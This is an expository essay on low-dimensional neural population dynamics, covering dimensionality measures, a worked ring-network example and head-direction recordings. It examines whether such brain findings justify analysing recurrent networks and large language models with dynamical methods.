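# Low-dimensional dynamics in brains and whether they justify analysing artificial networks the same way

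## The inference from brains to artificial networks

Neuroscientists can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons in a living brain, and they often find that a handful of shared patterns account for much of what the neurons do together. The study of these patterns and how they change over time is called neural population dynamics. In recent years, some researchers have proposed explaining the behaviour of artificial neural networks, including large language models, in the same way, by finding a few variables inside the network and the rule by which they change.

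### A reaching arm and 118 neurons

A well-known example comes from the motor cortex, a brain region involved in producing movement. *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012) describes a monkey that made 27 kinds of reach, some straight and some curved, while experimenters measured the firing rates of 118 neurons. They used single electrodes and averaged each neuron's rate over repetitions of the same reach, so this "population" is a composite, though implanted arrays that record many neurons at once gave a similar picture. The activity of individual neurons was confusing. A neuron's rate might rise, dip and rise again, and the reaches that made it fire most during preparation were almost uncorrelated with those that made it fire most during movement.

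The same data looked simple when plotted together in a well-chosen plane. Over the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, the neurons' combined firing traced an arc that turned in the same direction for every reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. Each arc's starting point depended on the activity just before the movement. Across the monkeys and data sets, this plane captured an average of 28% of the variance in firing rates, and two or three such planes together captured 50–70%. The arc is therefore a real feature of the data, but it leaves out much of the variance.

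Some vocabulary makes this more exact. *Population activity* is the activity of many neurons, or of many artificial units, at one moment, written as a list of numbers. With 118 neurons the list has 118 entries, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 118 axes, one per neuron. That space is the *state space*. As the firing rates change the point moves, and its path is a *trajectory*. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the present state and the present input determine how the state changes next. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, write the rule as

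dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t))

where x is the population state, u is whatever input reaches the circuit from outside, and f depends, among other things, on how the neurons connect to one another. Their illustration is a pendulum. Its state consists of two numbers, position and velocity, and the two together fix the rest of the swing. Position alone would not, since a bob at the bottom of its arc may be travelling either way. A push with a finger is an input. On this view of the motor cortex, preparing a reach sets the starting state, much as one lifts a pendulum to a certain height, and the dynamics (with further input) produce the movement from there.

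Nobody can look at 118 axes at once, which is where principal component analysis comes in. The method finds the direction in state space along which the data points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on; each direction is a weighted mixture of neurons. The analyst keeps the first few directions and drops the rest, and the share of the variance that survives measures how much of the activity the reduced picture holds. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, give an example with three neurons in which the first direction holds 73% of the variance and the first two hold 93%, so that a flat sheet can stand in for the full space. For a hundred neurons, according to Vyas and colleagues, ten to twenty dimensions often suffice to keep about 95%. They regard plots in two or three dimensions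 as useful for intuition, and want any quantitative analysis to keep enough dimensions for nearly all of the variance. (Counting straight directions is only one way to define dimension, and on a curved surface it can overstate the number.)

The coordinates along the retained directions are an example of *latent variables*: quantities that nobody measures directly, inferred from many units, that account for the activity the units share. In the simplest case, a population of N neurons is low-dimensional if

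x(t) ≈ W z(t) + b

where z is a list of d latent variables, with d much smaller than N, W holds the weight of each latent variable on each neuron, and b holds the average rates. So far this says nothing about dynamics. Principal component analysis ignores the order in which the points occurred: shuffle the moments in time and the same directions come out. Low-dimensional *dynamics* is the further claim that z has a rule of its own, dz/dt = g(z, u), so that the present values of a few variables, together with the input, predict their next values without any need to go back to the N neurons. The difference mattered in practice for Churchland and colleagues, who could not rely on principal components to pick out dynamical structure. They kept the top six, fitted a rotation within them, and plotted the plane in which the rotation was strongest.

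### Recurrent networks and transformers

The equation for a neural population applies almost unchanged to *recurrent networks*, artificial networks whose units feed back on each other. The same connection weights act at every time step, so the network's current state and the new input determine its next state. Vyas and colleagues describe two ways neuroscientists use these networks. They may fit a network to recorded activity and use it as a faster, cheaper substitute for experiments on the circuit, or they may train a network on the task the animal performed and then analyse how the network solves it. Much of that analysis derives from a method that David Sussillo and Omri Barak described in 2013, which searches for states where the network stops changing or nearly does.

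A *transformer*, the architecture behind today's large language models, fits the equation less neatly. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each by a long vector, the *residual stream*, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from that vector and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F_ℓ(h(ℓ), earlier tokens)

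F has a subscript because each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes from one layer to the next. *Chaos in reason* (2026) therefore calls the map across layers non-autonomous. The model does repeat a single rule when it generates text, since it adds each new token to the input and runs the whole network again. Anyone describing a transformer's dynamics therefore has to specify what counts as time. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes three candidates: layers, generated tokens and training steps.

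### The argument step by step

The inference from brains to large artificial networks can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Recorded populations of neurons follow low-dimensional dynamics.
2. This reflects how the circuit computes, and not only the task the animal performed or the analysis the researchers chose.
3. Training leads artificial networks to the same kind of solution.
4. The few dimensions found suffice to explain the behaviour.
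5. So large artificial networks can be understood by finding a few variables and the rule by which they change.

Plenty of evidence supports something close to the first premise. In *A neural manifold view of the brain*, Perich and Narain (2025) report low-dimensional structure in recordings from an increasing number of brain regions, behaviours and species. They attribute it to constraints both inside the circuit, such as its connectivity, and outside it, such as the behaviour itself. This mix of causes is a problem for the second premise. Ebitz and Hayden point out that an animal choosing left or right based on one piece of information needs only one dimension to represent the evidence. Laboratory tasks are often this simple. If the activity has few dimensions because the task was simple, it is a poor guide to a network that has to continue any text.

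The third premise is the bridge, and I think most of the weight rests on it.

Findings about monkey brains are evidence about language models only if something pushes both towards the same kind of solution. The best evidence for such a push comes from small recurrent networks. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) describe how networks trained on the same neuroscience-style task often converge on effectively one solution, typically built from fixed points (states at which the network stops changing) or other low-dimensional elements. This is encouraging for small networks on small tasks, but it does not show how a transformer with billions of weights handles a varied task.

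A large share of variance explained by a few dimensions does not establish the fourth premise, because the output may depend on a direction along which the activity hardly varies. Hawes and Nolan (2026) observe in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* that researchers often treat connectivity beyond the dominant patterns as residual complexity. They find this reasonable for many simple tasks, such as sorting stimuli into categories or timing a response, but doubtful where a network must stay accurate under variable inputs and handle conditions absent from its training.

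Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only by analogy, because it concerns a different architecture and a far wider range of tasks. Also, if someone established the third and fourth premises directly for a large language model, the recordings from monkeys would add little to the case for analysing the model this way.

A purely practical version of the inference is to try the method on the network in question and see whether it works. This version does not need the first two premises, and it needs the third only for this particular network, which must turn out to have some usable low-dimensional structure. It still needs the fourth, so somebody has to change the variables the analysis found and check that the behaviour changes as predicted. Artificial networks suit this test unusually well because an experimenter can read every unit and set it to any value.

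Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, makes a similar distinction within neuroscience. His weak principle is that reducing dimensions is a convenient tool for making sense of complicated data, and his strong principle is that it reveals the signal with which the circuit actually operates. The practical version of the inference needs only the weak principle, but then success on one network and task is no reason to expect that a few variables will fully describe the next. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, come close to this position when they recommend the same geometrical tools for brains and artificial networks because both present a similar problem of interpretation. This is a more modest claim than that the two share a solution, and it is much easier to defend.

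### Who draws the inference

In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two ways of explaining cognition. The "Sherringtonian" view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains it by specific neurons and the connections between them. The "Hopfieldian" view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by spaces of population activity and movement within or between them. For example, a monkey might watch a cloud of moving dots and judge which way most of them are going. In a Sherringtonian account, neurons in one area respond to the motion and send signals to neurons in another, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. In a Hopfieldian account, the state of a whole population moves along an axis that corresponds to the choice, and a single neuron matters only through its contribution to that movement.

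Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view for cognition mainly because they think explaining cognition requires representations (states that are *about* something) and computations over them. Low dimensionality is secondary. They also allow that a Sherringtonian can accept low-dimensional dynamics, as long as the wiring that generates them is the primary explanation. A rotation in motor cortex therefore does not decide between the two views. Some neuroscientists doubt that anyone has to choose, and a 2023 CCN conference session, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, was about bringing the two together. Barack and Krakauer were both among the speakers.

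Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the contrast to machine learning in *Representation Engineering*. They liken mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into circuits of neurons or features, to the Sherringtonian view, and present their own approach as the Hopfieldian alternative. They argue against relying on circuits partly because finding one takes considerable manual effort. They also cite evidence that some deep networks keep working after entire layers are removed, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This evidence may count against some circuit explanations, but it does not show that a few variables are enough to explain a network.

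Their basic method is to give a language model prompts designed to bring out a concept such as honesty, collect the model's internal activity, and fit a linear model that yields a direction for the concept. These techniques raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 18.1 percentage points over the unaided model. This is good evidence that directions in population activity are useful for influencing behaviour. It is much weaker evidence for the conclusion about dynamics, because a direction for honesty does not specify how the network's state changes. Representation engineering uses the Hopfieldian view's approach to population activity but largely omits its account of dynamics.

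*Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) treats a language model's step-by-step reasoning as movement between low-dimensional spaces, and keeps only the first principal component at each selected layer. That was a choice, made so that each space would stand for one concept, and is not evidence that the model reasons in one dimension. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) justify their approach by the success of dynamical methods in neuroscience, but grant that transformers lack the inherent dynamics of recurrent networks. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a similar justification and uses measures that neuroscientists devised to distinguish brain states.

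By November 2026, Farid had condensed about 200 papers from this literature into a dictionary that matches fifteen concepts from nonlinear dynamics to language models and marks each match as proved, measured or conjectured. Farid starts from the unqualified claim that language models are dynamical systems, but acknowledges that this approach has had little practical use so far. Controllers derived from the analysis stop a model from falling into repetitive loops, but they do not yet beat the best fixed setting of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word.

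## What it means for neural activity to be low-dimensional

The first premise of the inference is that recorded neural populations follow low-dimensional dynamics. Testing this premise requires specifying which dimension is meant, because neuroscientists use the word "dimension" for several different counts. For a single population, these counts can range from one to the number of neurons. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, regard the lack of a common terminology as a central difficulty. Five of these counts matter for the argument.

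### Five ways to count

The simplest measure of dimensionality is the number of units, N, which Jazayeri and Ostojic call the ambient dimension. It depends only on how many neurons the experimenters recorded.

The *embedding dimension* is the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity. In practice, researchers count the principal components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common threshold, but other studies use 90% or 95%, and the choice can change the estimated dimension considerably.

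The *participation ratio* needs no threshold, which is the advantage that *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* cites for using it. Write λ₁, λ₂, … for the variances along the principal axes. These are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the whole list is the *spectrum*. Then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio is 1 if one axis holds all the variance, and M if M axes share it equally. Three axes with 70%, 20% and 10% of the variance give 1/(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 1.9. Because the shares are squared, small eigenvalues add almost nothing to the denominator, even when there are thousands of them.

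The *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest number of continuous coordinates needed to specify where the activity lies on its surface. Jazayeri and Ostojic use a ring to show how this differs from embedding dimension. One angle locates any point on a ring, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. A flat ring fits in a plane, so its embedding dimension is 2. A warped ring, like a bent rubber band, may need three straight axes or many more, but its intrinsic dimension is still 1.

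The last count is the number of *latent variables in the dynamics*, meaning the variables that the rule of change contains. Jazayeri and Ostojic use "latent variable" for each independent coordinate of the activity, so their number of latent variables equals the intrinsic dimension by definition. I keep the two counts separate because they can differ. Without friction, a single swing of the pendulum traces a closed loop in its state space, and one number locates the pendulum on that loop, but the rule that covers every possible swing needs two variables.

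The word "manifold" causes a related confusion. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, recommend calling the flat region that principal component analysis finds a *subspace*, and keeping "manifold" for a shape that is reproducible and possibly curved. Principal component analysis returns a subspace for any data, but a researcher has to infer that a manifold exists and defend that inference.

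### A ring of units that switch on and off

Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, constructed a recurrent network simple enough that one can work out all five counts with pencil and paper. It has N units, placed at random around a ring, with unit i at angle θ_i. Each unit has an input level x_i and an output r_i. The output is 1 when the input is zero or above, and 0 otherwise. The inputs obey

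dx_i/dt = −x_i + (1/N) Σ_j W_ij r_j

so that each input decays towards zero unless other units sustain it. The weight from unit j to unit i is a shifted cosine of the angle between them:

W_ij = J cos(θ_i − θ_j − Δ)

Each unit therefore most strongly excites the units an angle Δ further round the ring and inhibits the units opposite those. J sets the overall strength.

The cosine of a difference splits into two products, which gives

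W_ij = J [cos θ_i cos(θ_j + Δ) + sin θ_i sin(θ_j + Δ)]

However many units there are, the weight matrix has rank 2, meaning that two independent patterns suffice to build it. The units receive different mixtures of the same two network-wide sums. Any other pattern in the inputs gets no support and dies away, and what remains has the form

x_i = z₁ cos θ_i + z₂ sin θ_i

The two numbers z₁ and z₂ now determine all N inputs. If we write them in terms of a length a and an angle ψ, with z₁ = a cos ψ and z₂ = a sin ψ, the input to unit i is a cos(θ_i − ψ). This is positive only for units within a quarter turn of ψ, so at any moment half the ring is active, and ψ marks the middle of that half.

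It remains to find how a and ψ change. In a very large network the sum over active units becomes an integral over the active half of the ring, which comes to a push of strength J/π in the direction ψ + Δ. The variables therefore obey

dz/dt = −z + (J/π) (cos(ψ + Δ), sin(ψ + Δ))

Schmutz and colleagues choose J = π√2 and Δ = 45 degrees, so that the push has an outward part and a sideways part, both of size 1. In terms of length and angle,

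da/dt = 1 − a  and  dψ/dt = 1/a

The length settles at 1 whether it starts above or below, and after that the angle turns at a constant speed. This is a *limit cycle*, a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach and then follow indefinitely. On the ring, it looks like a block of active units, half the circumference long, that keeps travelling around. The derivation assumes infinitely many units, but a simulation with 1,000 behaved almost exactly as predicted.

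### The ring's five dimensions

The inputs always lie in a plane, since z₁ and z₂ determine them through fixed weights. The outputs, which represent the firing rates an experimenter would record, do not fit in any flat subspace with fewer than N dimensions. As the active block travels, units switch on or off one at a time, and each switch moves the state along that unit's own axis, so a full turn moves it along all N axes. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows without limit as units are added.

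The spectrum gives a fuller picture. Every unit is on for half the cycle. Two units separated by an angle δ are in different states for a fraction δ/π of the time, so their correlation is 1 − 2δ/π. That is close to 1 for neighbours, 0 for units a quarter turn apart and −1 for opposite units. Because the correlation depends only on the separation, the principal axes are waves around the ring, cos(mθ) and sin(mθ) for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The share of the variance along each is

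λ = (1/π) ∫₀^π (1 − 2δ/π) cos(mδ) dδ

which equals 4/(π²m²) for odd m and zero for even m. The even waves drop out because they take equal values at opposite points of the ring, where the units are always in opposite states. A cosine and a sine of the same m have equal variance, so the eigenvalues come in equal pairs.

The first pair holds 81% of the variance, so the outputs have an embedding dimension of 2 by the common 80% criterion. The dimension rises to 4 at a 90% threshold, 9 at 95%, 41 at 99% and about 400 at 99.9%. None of the variance comes from noise, because the network is deterministic and not chaotic.

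For the participation ratio, the eigenvalues sum to 1. Their squares sum to

2 × (16/π⁴) × (1 + 1/3⁴ + 1/5⁴ + …) = 2 × (16/π⁴) × (π⁴/96) = 1/3

so the ratio is exactly 3. There is a quick check. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* derives a limit for very large populations which, when all neurons have the same variance, reduces to one divided by the mean squared correlation between pairs. On the ring the correlations spread evenly between −1 and 1. Their mean square is 1/3, and the ratio again comes to 3.

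For a large network on its limit cycle, the five counts are:

| Count | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | N | N |
| Embedding dimension (all variance) | 2 | N, with no finite limit |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 3 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 |
| Latent variables in the dynamics | 2 | 2 |

The intrinsic dimension is 1 because a stays fixed on the cycle and the angle ψ alone determines which units are on. If a disturbance pushes the network off its cycle and halves a, the same half of the ring stays on, because halving every input leaves its sign unchanged. A snapshot of the outputs therefore looks normal, and the only difference is that the active block moves twice as fast for a while. An analysis that ignores the order of events, such as principal component analysis, cannot detect this second latent variable, a, from the outputs.

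Even a perfect recording of the cycle would not be enough to determine the number of latent variables. Schmutz and colleagues describe a second network with rank-4 weights and four latent variables. If the extra two start at zero, they stay there, and the network can settle into the same cycle as the first, with the same outputs and spectrum. An experimenter could tell the two networks apart only by disturbing them in a direction that the undisturbed activity never takes.

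Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects which information a population carries, while embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes it. The ring fits this proposal well, because its inputs and outputs carry the same information, an angle, but the switching of the units turns a flat circle into a curve that winds through every available dimension. A downstream unit that adds up the inputs with fixed weights can produce only a sine wave as the cycle runs, while one that adds up the outputs can produce square waves, triangular waves and many other periodic signals. According to Jazayeri and Ostojic, a high embedding dimension makes it easier to extract several variables without interference, but can harm generalisation to new situations. They also warn that an experimenter who can read out a variable with a weighted sum has not shown that the brain reads it that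 way.

### Spectra and the number of latent variables

Many large recordings have spectra with a long tail, in which the nth largest eigenvalue shrinks roughly as n^(−α). For the ring, the exponent α is 2. Schmutz and colleagues studied a more general set-up to see whether the number of latent variables behind the activity can be inferred from α.

They take d latent variables, spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, and feed them to a large number of units through random weights. A unit stays silent until its input passes a threshold, and above that its output is the excess raised to a power p. With p = 0 the unit is a switch, like those on the ring. With p = 1 its output rises in a straight line, as in the rectified linear units common in artificial networks. They conjecture that

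α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1)

and that the position of the threshold makes no difference. The ring is the case p = 0 and d = 2, for which the formula gives 2, as it should.

The formula depends on smoothness because the principal axes are smooth waves, and it takes many of them to build a sudden jump. Units that switch abruptly therefore have slowly falling spectra. A larger p makes the onset gentler and the spectrum steeper. More latent variables make the spectrum flatter, because there are more distinct waves at each level of fineness and the variance spreads over all of them. The general formula extrapolates from earlier mathematical work on p = 0 and p = 1 with the threshold at zero. It agreed with simulations of 20,000 units for two, three and four latent variables and for p between 0 and 2.

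The formula has two unknowns, the number of latent variables and the type of unit, but a spectrum supplies only one number, the exponent. An exponent of 2 could come from two latent variables and switching units, four latent variables and rectified linear units, or six latent variables and units that square their input. For an exponent of 1.1, the corresponding numbers of latent variables are 11, 31 and 51. Small errors also matter when the exponent is close to 1. With rectified linear units, a change from 1.10 to 1.15 lowers the estimate from 31 latent variables to 21. The formula also assumes random weights and latent variables spread evenly over a sphere, which may not hold for real neurons.

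A long tail can arise from a few latent variables that individual neurons transform nonlinearly, or from inputs that already fill many dimensions. To separate these cases, Schmutz and colleagues fit a model that predicts the activity of one group of neurons from another group through a narrow bottleneck. The model applies only one set of weights and one simple nonlinearity after the bottleneck, so the bottleneck's width estimates the embedding dimension of the neurons' inputs. A more flexible read-out with several layers would estimate something closer to the intrinsic dimension. On simulated data with two latent variables, the method recovered both and accounted for all the variance, whereas a linear method needed more dimensions. Schmutz and colleagues then applied the method to recordings from mouse visual cortex, where the results depended on what the animals were seeing.

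### Tuning curves and strongly curved manifolds

Real neurons do not switch cleanly between two levels like those in the ring example, but De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, show that much more ordinary neurons have a similar effect. They start from *tuning curves*, which describe how a neuron's firing rate depends on some variable, such as the orientation of a line or the animal's location. In many brain regions, the neurons have tuning curves of roughly the same shape, centred on different values. A simple version uses bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves of width σ, with centres spaced evenly over the range of the variable.

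For a single circular variable, scaled so that a full circle has length 1, the principal axes are waves, as they were for the ring. The variance along a wave of frequency m is proportional to exp(−4π²σ²m²). This spectrum eventually drops very fast because bell curves are smooth, but narrow bumps require high-frequency waves. Although a single number describes the activity, capturing 95% of the variance takes about 0.44/σ axes, which is four or five when σ = 0.1 and 44 when σ = 0.01.

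The embedding dimension is far larger when there are several variables. Each wave then has a frequency for every variable, and the number of waves up to a given frequency grows like the volume of a ball in D dimensions, where D is the intrinsic dimension. The high-frequency waves are individually weak, but there are so many that together they hold most of the variance. De and Chaudhuri prove that the embedding dimension grows at least exponentially with D unless the tuning is so broad that each neuron responds appreciably to every value. Eight variables with fairly broad bell-shaped tuning require more than 600,000 axes to reach 95% of the variance. A general theorem shows that almost any smooth eight-dimensional surface can fit into a space of 17 dimensions, so the larger number results from how the neurons are tuned, not just from having eight variables.

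The participation ratio also grows exponentially with the number of variables when a neuron's response is the product of separate responses to each variable, as when attention scales up a response to a visual stimulus. The ratios for the individual variables multiply, so if one variable alone gives a ratio of 3, eight similar variables give 3⁸, or 6,561. Here exponential growth does not require narrow tuning, and De and Chaudhuri also find it for S-shaped response curves.

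Linear methods can mislead researchers who study these codes. The most obvious mistake is to conclude from many substantial principal components that the population encodes many variables. Comparing recordings is also risky. The measured embedding dimension rises with the number of recorded neurons until it levels off at its true value, so a larger recording of the same population can look more complex. Researchers also often use principal component analysis to reduce the dimensionality of their data before applying another method. The leading components of these codes are the slowest waves, and keeping only those blurs the differences between nearby values that the narrow tuning had preserved.

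These theorems are about idealised populations of noiseless neurons that together cover the whole space of possible values. Noise would raise the embedding dimension further, so leaving it out does not weaken the conclusion. The assumption about tuning matters more. De and Chaudhuri think their results apply most naturally to sensory areas, to the hippocampus (a region involved in memory and navigation) and to areas where few neurons are active at once. Place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations, can each fire in less than 1% of a large enclosure. Neurons that track head direction have broad tuning, so the overestimate may be modest for them.

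If linear methods are unsuitable, we need to explain why they have so often found clear structure. De and Chaudhuri suggest that laboratory tasks may explore too few conditions for the high embedding dimension to appear. If so, it should rise steeply as experimenters add task variables. Alternatively, brain regions may differ. Motor cortex may work mainly by turning a starting state into a pattern of activity over time, in which case its embedding dimension would reflect the dynamics and could be low. The rotations that Churchland and colleagues found there would then be an unreliable guide to visual cortex.

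Several popular methods are designed for curved surfaces, but Bayones and colleagues caution that the pictures these methods produce can distort the geometry and therefore need validation.

### How much of the dispute is verbal

These distinctions matter to a public argument among neuroscientists about whether neural activity is low-dimensional. Early recordings of dozens to hundreds of neurons seemed low-dimensional, while recent recordings of far larger populations in mice seem high-dimensional. *Dimensionality* (Perich, September 2026) asks whether the concept is neuroscience's "red herring". Matthew Perich, whose review with Narain presents low-dimensional structure as widespread, argues there that the two sides probably do not disagree. He compares neural activity to an article printed on a sheet of paper and folded into an origami crane. The same paper is two-dimensional as a flat sheet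 and three-dimensional as a crane, and which form is useful depends on whether someone wants to read the article or find the wings.

Perich makes the same point about grid cells, neurons that help an animal keep track of its location. One well-known data set has over a hundred dimensions if you count neurons, about six if you count straight axes, and two if you count coordinates on the doughnut-shaped surface where the activity lies. Perich considers all three answers valid. Which is most useful depends on the experimenter's purpose, and he worries that arguments over "high" and "low" distract from what the circuit is doing.

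The ring network supports his central point. One group could record its outputs and report a dimension in the hundreds, another could report a dimension of one, and both would be correct. A high embedding dimension is therefore not by itself evidence against the first premise of the inference, and a low one is not good evidence for it, because the premise is about the rule by which activity changes.

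Even after everyone has defined their terms, several disagreements remain, some of them about measurement. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the conflict between reports of high and low dimensionality to unreliable estimators of intrinsic dimension. Two groups can therefore agree on the definition and still get incompatible numbers from similar data. Jazayeri and Ostojic note that most methods seem to overestimate both intrinsic and embedding dimension when the data are noisy.

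Other disagreements are about the brain. Perich deliberately takes no position on whether any particular region has a low or high dimension of either kind, but he expects both kinds to be higher than the early studies suggested, because those studies used constrained laboratory tasks. How much higher is still unknown, and if the difference is large, the first premise might not hold for natural behaviour.

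Researchers also dispute what low dimensionality would reveal about the circuit. Many have taken it as a sign of specially organised wiring, but Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, find that randomly connected networks have similar dimensionality once the calculation allows for the short duration of real recordings.

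Finally, researchers differ over what kind of thing a neural manifold is. Perich and Narain hold that manifolds describe "a meaningful biological entity", the collective states that a population can reach under its constraints. This is a stronger claim than Humphries's weak principle. But the criteria for a manifold are loose. An earlier essay by Perich, The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, sets three conditions: the activity stays on a surface, the surface is smooth and continuous, and its intrinsic dimension is smaller than the number of neurons. There is no limit on the embedding dimension. A population of 1,000 neurons with an intrinsic dimension of 400 would meet all three conditions, but nobody could explain a network, biological or artificial, by plotting 400 variables and reading off the rule by which they change.

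## Recordings in which a few dimensions describe the population

Recordings from animals as different as worms and monkeys support the first premise in two ways. In some, a few components accounted for much of the variance in the activity. In others, from two systems that track an animal's direction and position, the activity had a shape that theorists had predicted years before anyone could look for it. Both results count as low-dimensional, but activity is much less likely to match a predicted shape by accident.

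### A few components in locusts, monkeys and worms

Vyas and colleagues list a 2003 study of smell in locusts, by Mark Stopfer and colleagues, among the early examples of the dynamical approach. Stopfer's group presented odours at several concentrations while recording projection neurons, which carry odour signals onward from the first processing station in the locust's brain. They then used a nonlinear method to draw the population's response as a path in three dimensions. Paths for the same odour at different concentrations lay near one another, and different odours produced clearly separate families of paths. This layout shows how one population can carry both the identity of an odour and its strength. But the group chose three dimensions for the drawing, so it does not measure how many dimensions are needed to describe the activity.

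The rotations in monkey motor cortex come with more numbers. Besides the 118 neurons described earlier, Churchland and colleagues had data from three more monkeys: in all, 469 single neurons from motor and premotor cortex and another 364 units from implanted arrays, in nine data sets with 27 to 108 kinds of reach. Within the top six principal components of each data set they fitted the rule

dx/dt = M x, with M = −Mᵀ

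A matrix with this symmetry can rotate the state but cannot stretch or shrink it, so the quality of the fit shows how much of the moment-to-moment change is rotation. The plane with the strongest rotation captured 28% of the variance, about as much as the second and third principal components together (29%).

A method designed to find rotations might find them in any data, so Churchland and colleagues ran several controls. When they shuffled the data, the rotations disappeared. Simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, matched to the real recordings in number and noise, showed no consistent rotation. Neither did simulated neurons that responded to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, nor recordings from the monkeys' muscles. The team also showed how rotations could generate a reach, even though reaching is not rhythmic. A model with one fast and one slow rotation, started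 from a different state for each reach, reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This makes the mechanism plausible but does not establish that the cortex uses it.

Many laboratories have since run the same analysis. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) lists applications to monkeys, humans and rodents, in regions as far from movement control as visual and auditory cortex. The list shows only where the analysis has been applied, and rotations are not universal even within the motor system. They are largely absent from the supplementary motor area, which neighbours the motor cortex, and they do not appear in the motor cortex when monkeys grasp objects. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* questions what rotations reveal even during reaching.

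In monkeys, experimenters record only a tiny sample of the relevant neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons in its whole body, so recording most of its brain is feasible. *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Kato, Kaplan and colleagues, 2015) used calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, to record nearly all the neurons in the worm's brain at once. Most of the active neurons took part in one coordinated pattern. When plotted along its leading components, the brain's state moved smoothly around a cycle, and different stretches of the cycle corresponded to commands for different actions. Researchers can identify these commands because the activity of some well-studied neurons indicates, for example, which direction the worm is crawling.

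Kato and colleagues immobilised the worms, and they regard the result as evidence that the brain's representation of behaviour persists without the behaviour. That reading is reasonable, and it means that feedback from movement did not create the cycle. However, later brain-wide recordings found very different dynamics in worms that were free to move, so the simple cycle may describe immobilised worms well but not freely moving ones.

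### The head-direction ring

Each head-direction cell fires most when the animal faces that cell's preferred direction. Around two decades before the recordings described here, theorists proposed a circuit that could produce such cells. In this circuit, neurons with similar preferred directions excite one another and inhibit the rest, so the activity settles into a single bump. The bump can rest anywhere around a ring of neurons, and signals about turning move it along the ring. These resting states form a *continuous attractor*, a continuous family of states to which the network returns after a disturbance.

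The model predicts that the population's states form a ring, whatever the shape of the individual tuning curves. The ring should persist when sensory input is removed, with no position on it favoured over another. States pushed off the ring should return to it.

Researchers tested these predictions on recordings from the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus of seven mice, taken while the animals foraged in an open space and while they slept. The populations were small, with 37, 10 and 22 cells in three of the mice. To find the shape of the data, the researchers used *persistent homology*, which places a ball around every data point and grows all the balls together. As the balls merge, holes appear in the combined shape and later fill in. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes probably belong to the underlying shape, while brief ones usually come from noise. In the waking data, one ring-shaped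 hole lasted far longer than the others.

The researchers then fitted a closed curve through the points and used distance along the curve as an angle. They did this without using the mouse's head direction, yet the angle closely tracked the measured direction once they had matched the starting point and direction of rotation. The angle accounted for about 94% of the covariance between neurons, compared with about 75% for the measured head direction. These percentages are shares of the activity the neurons had in common, so they are not comparable with the 28% for the rotations, which is a share of all the variance. Principal component analysis often failed to reveal the ring because it was too convoluted to lie in a plane.

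A one-dimensional task cannot explain this result, because the foraging mice varied their location, heading, running speed and turning speed. That behaviour has at least five dimensions, but these neurons tracked only one. The sleep recordings are stronger evidence, because the states lay on practically the same ring during REM sleep, when no outside directional information was coming in. The angle drifted at random, with no preferred positions, and states away from the ring tended to move back towards it. The recordings could not show whether the thalamus generates the ring alone or with other regions.

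The speed of the drift provided a quantitative test of a model with one latent variable, and the model's failure pointed to a missing source of noise. If each of N neurons has its own independent noise, almost all of that noise pushes the population off the ring, and only about 1/N of it pushes along the ring. A model with this kind of noise predicted drift 20 to 50 times slower than the mice showed. Noise in the turning signal pushes directly along the ring, and adding a modest amount of it to the model removed the discrepancy.

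Describing the activity of the same neurons in non-REM sleep required another variable. The population's states then spread over a cone, with the waking ring around its rim. The angle still represented a direction, while distance from the tip reflected the overall level of activity, which rose and fell slowly. Sometimes the state swept across the cone at about eight times its waking speed. The theorists' model circuit could reproduce the cone if its overall drive fluctuated. To reproduce the sweeps, it also needed fluctuations in the turning signal that lasted about 200 milliseconds. The mechanism may therefore be the same in waking and sleep, with different inputs. But the number of latent variables rose from one to at least two without any change in the wiring, so it depends on the circuit's condition.

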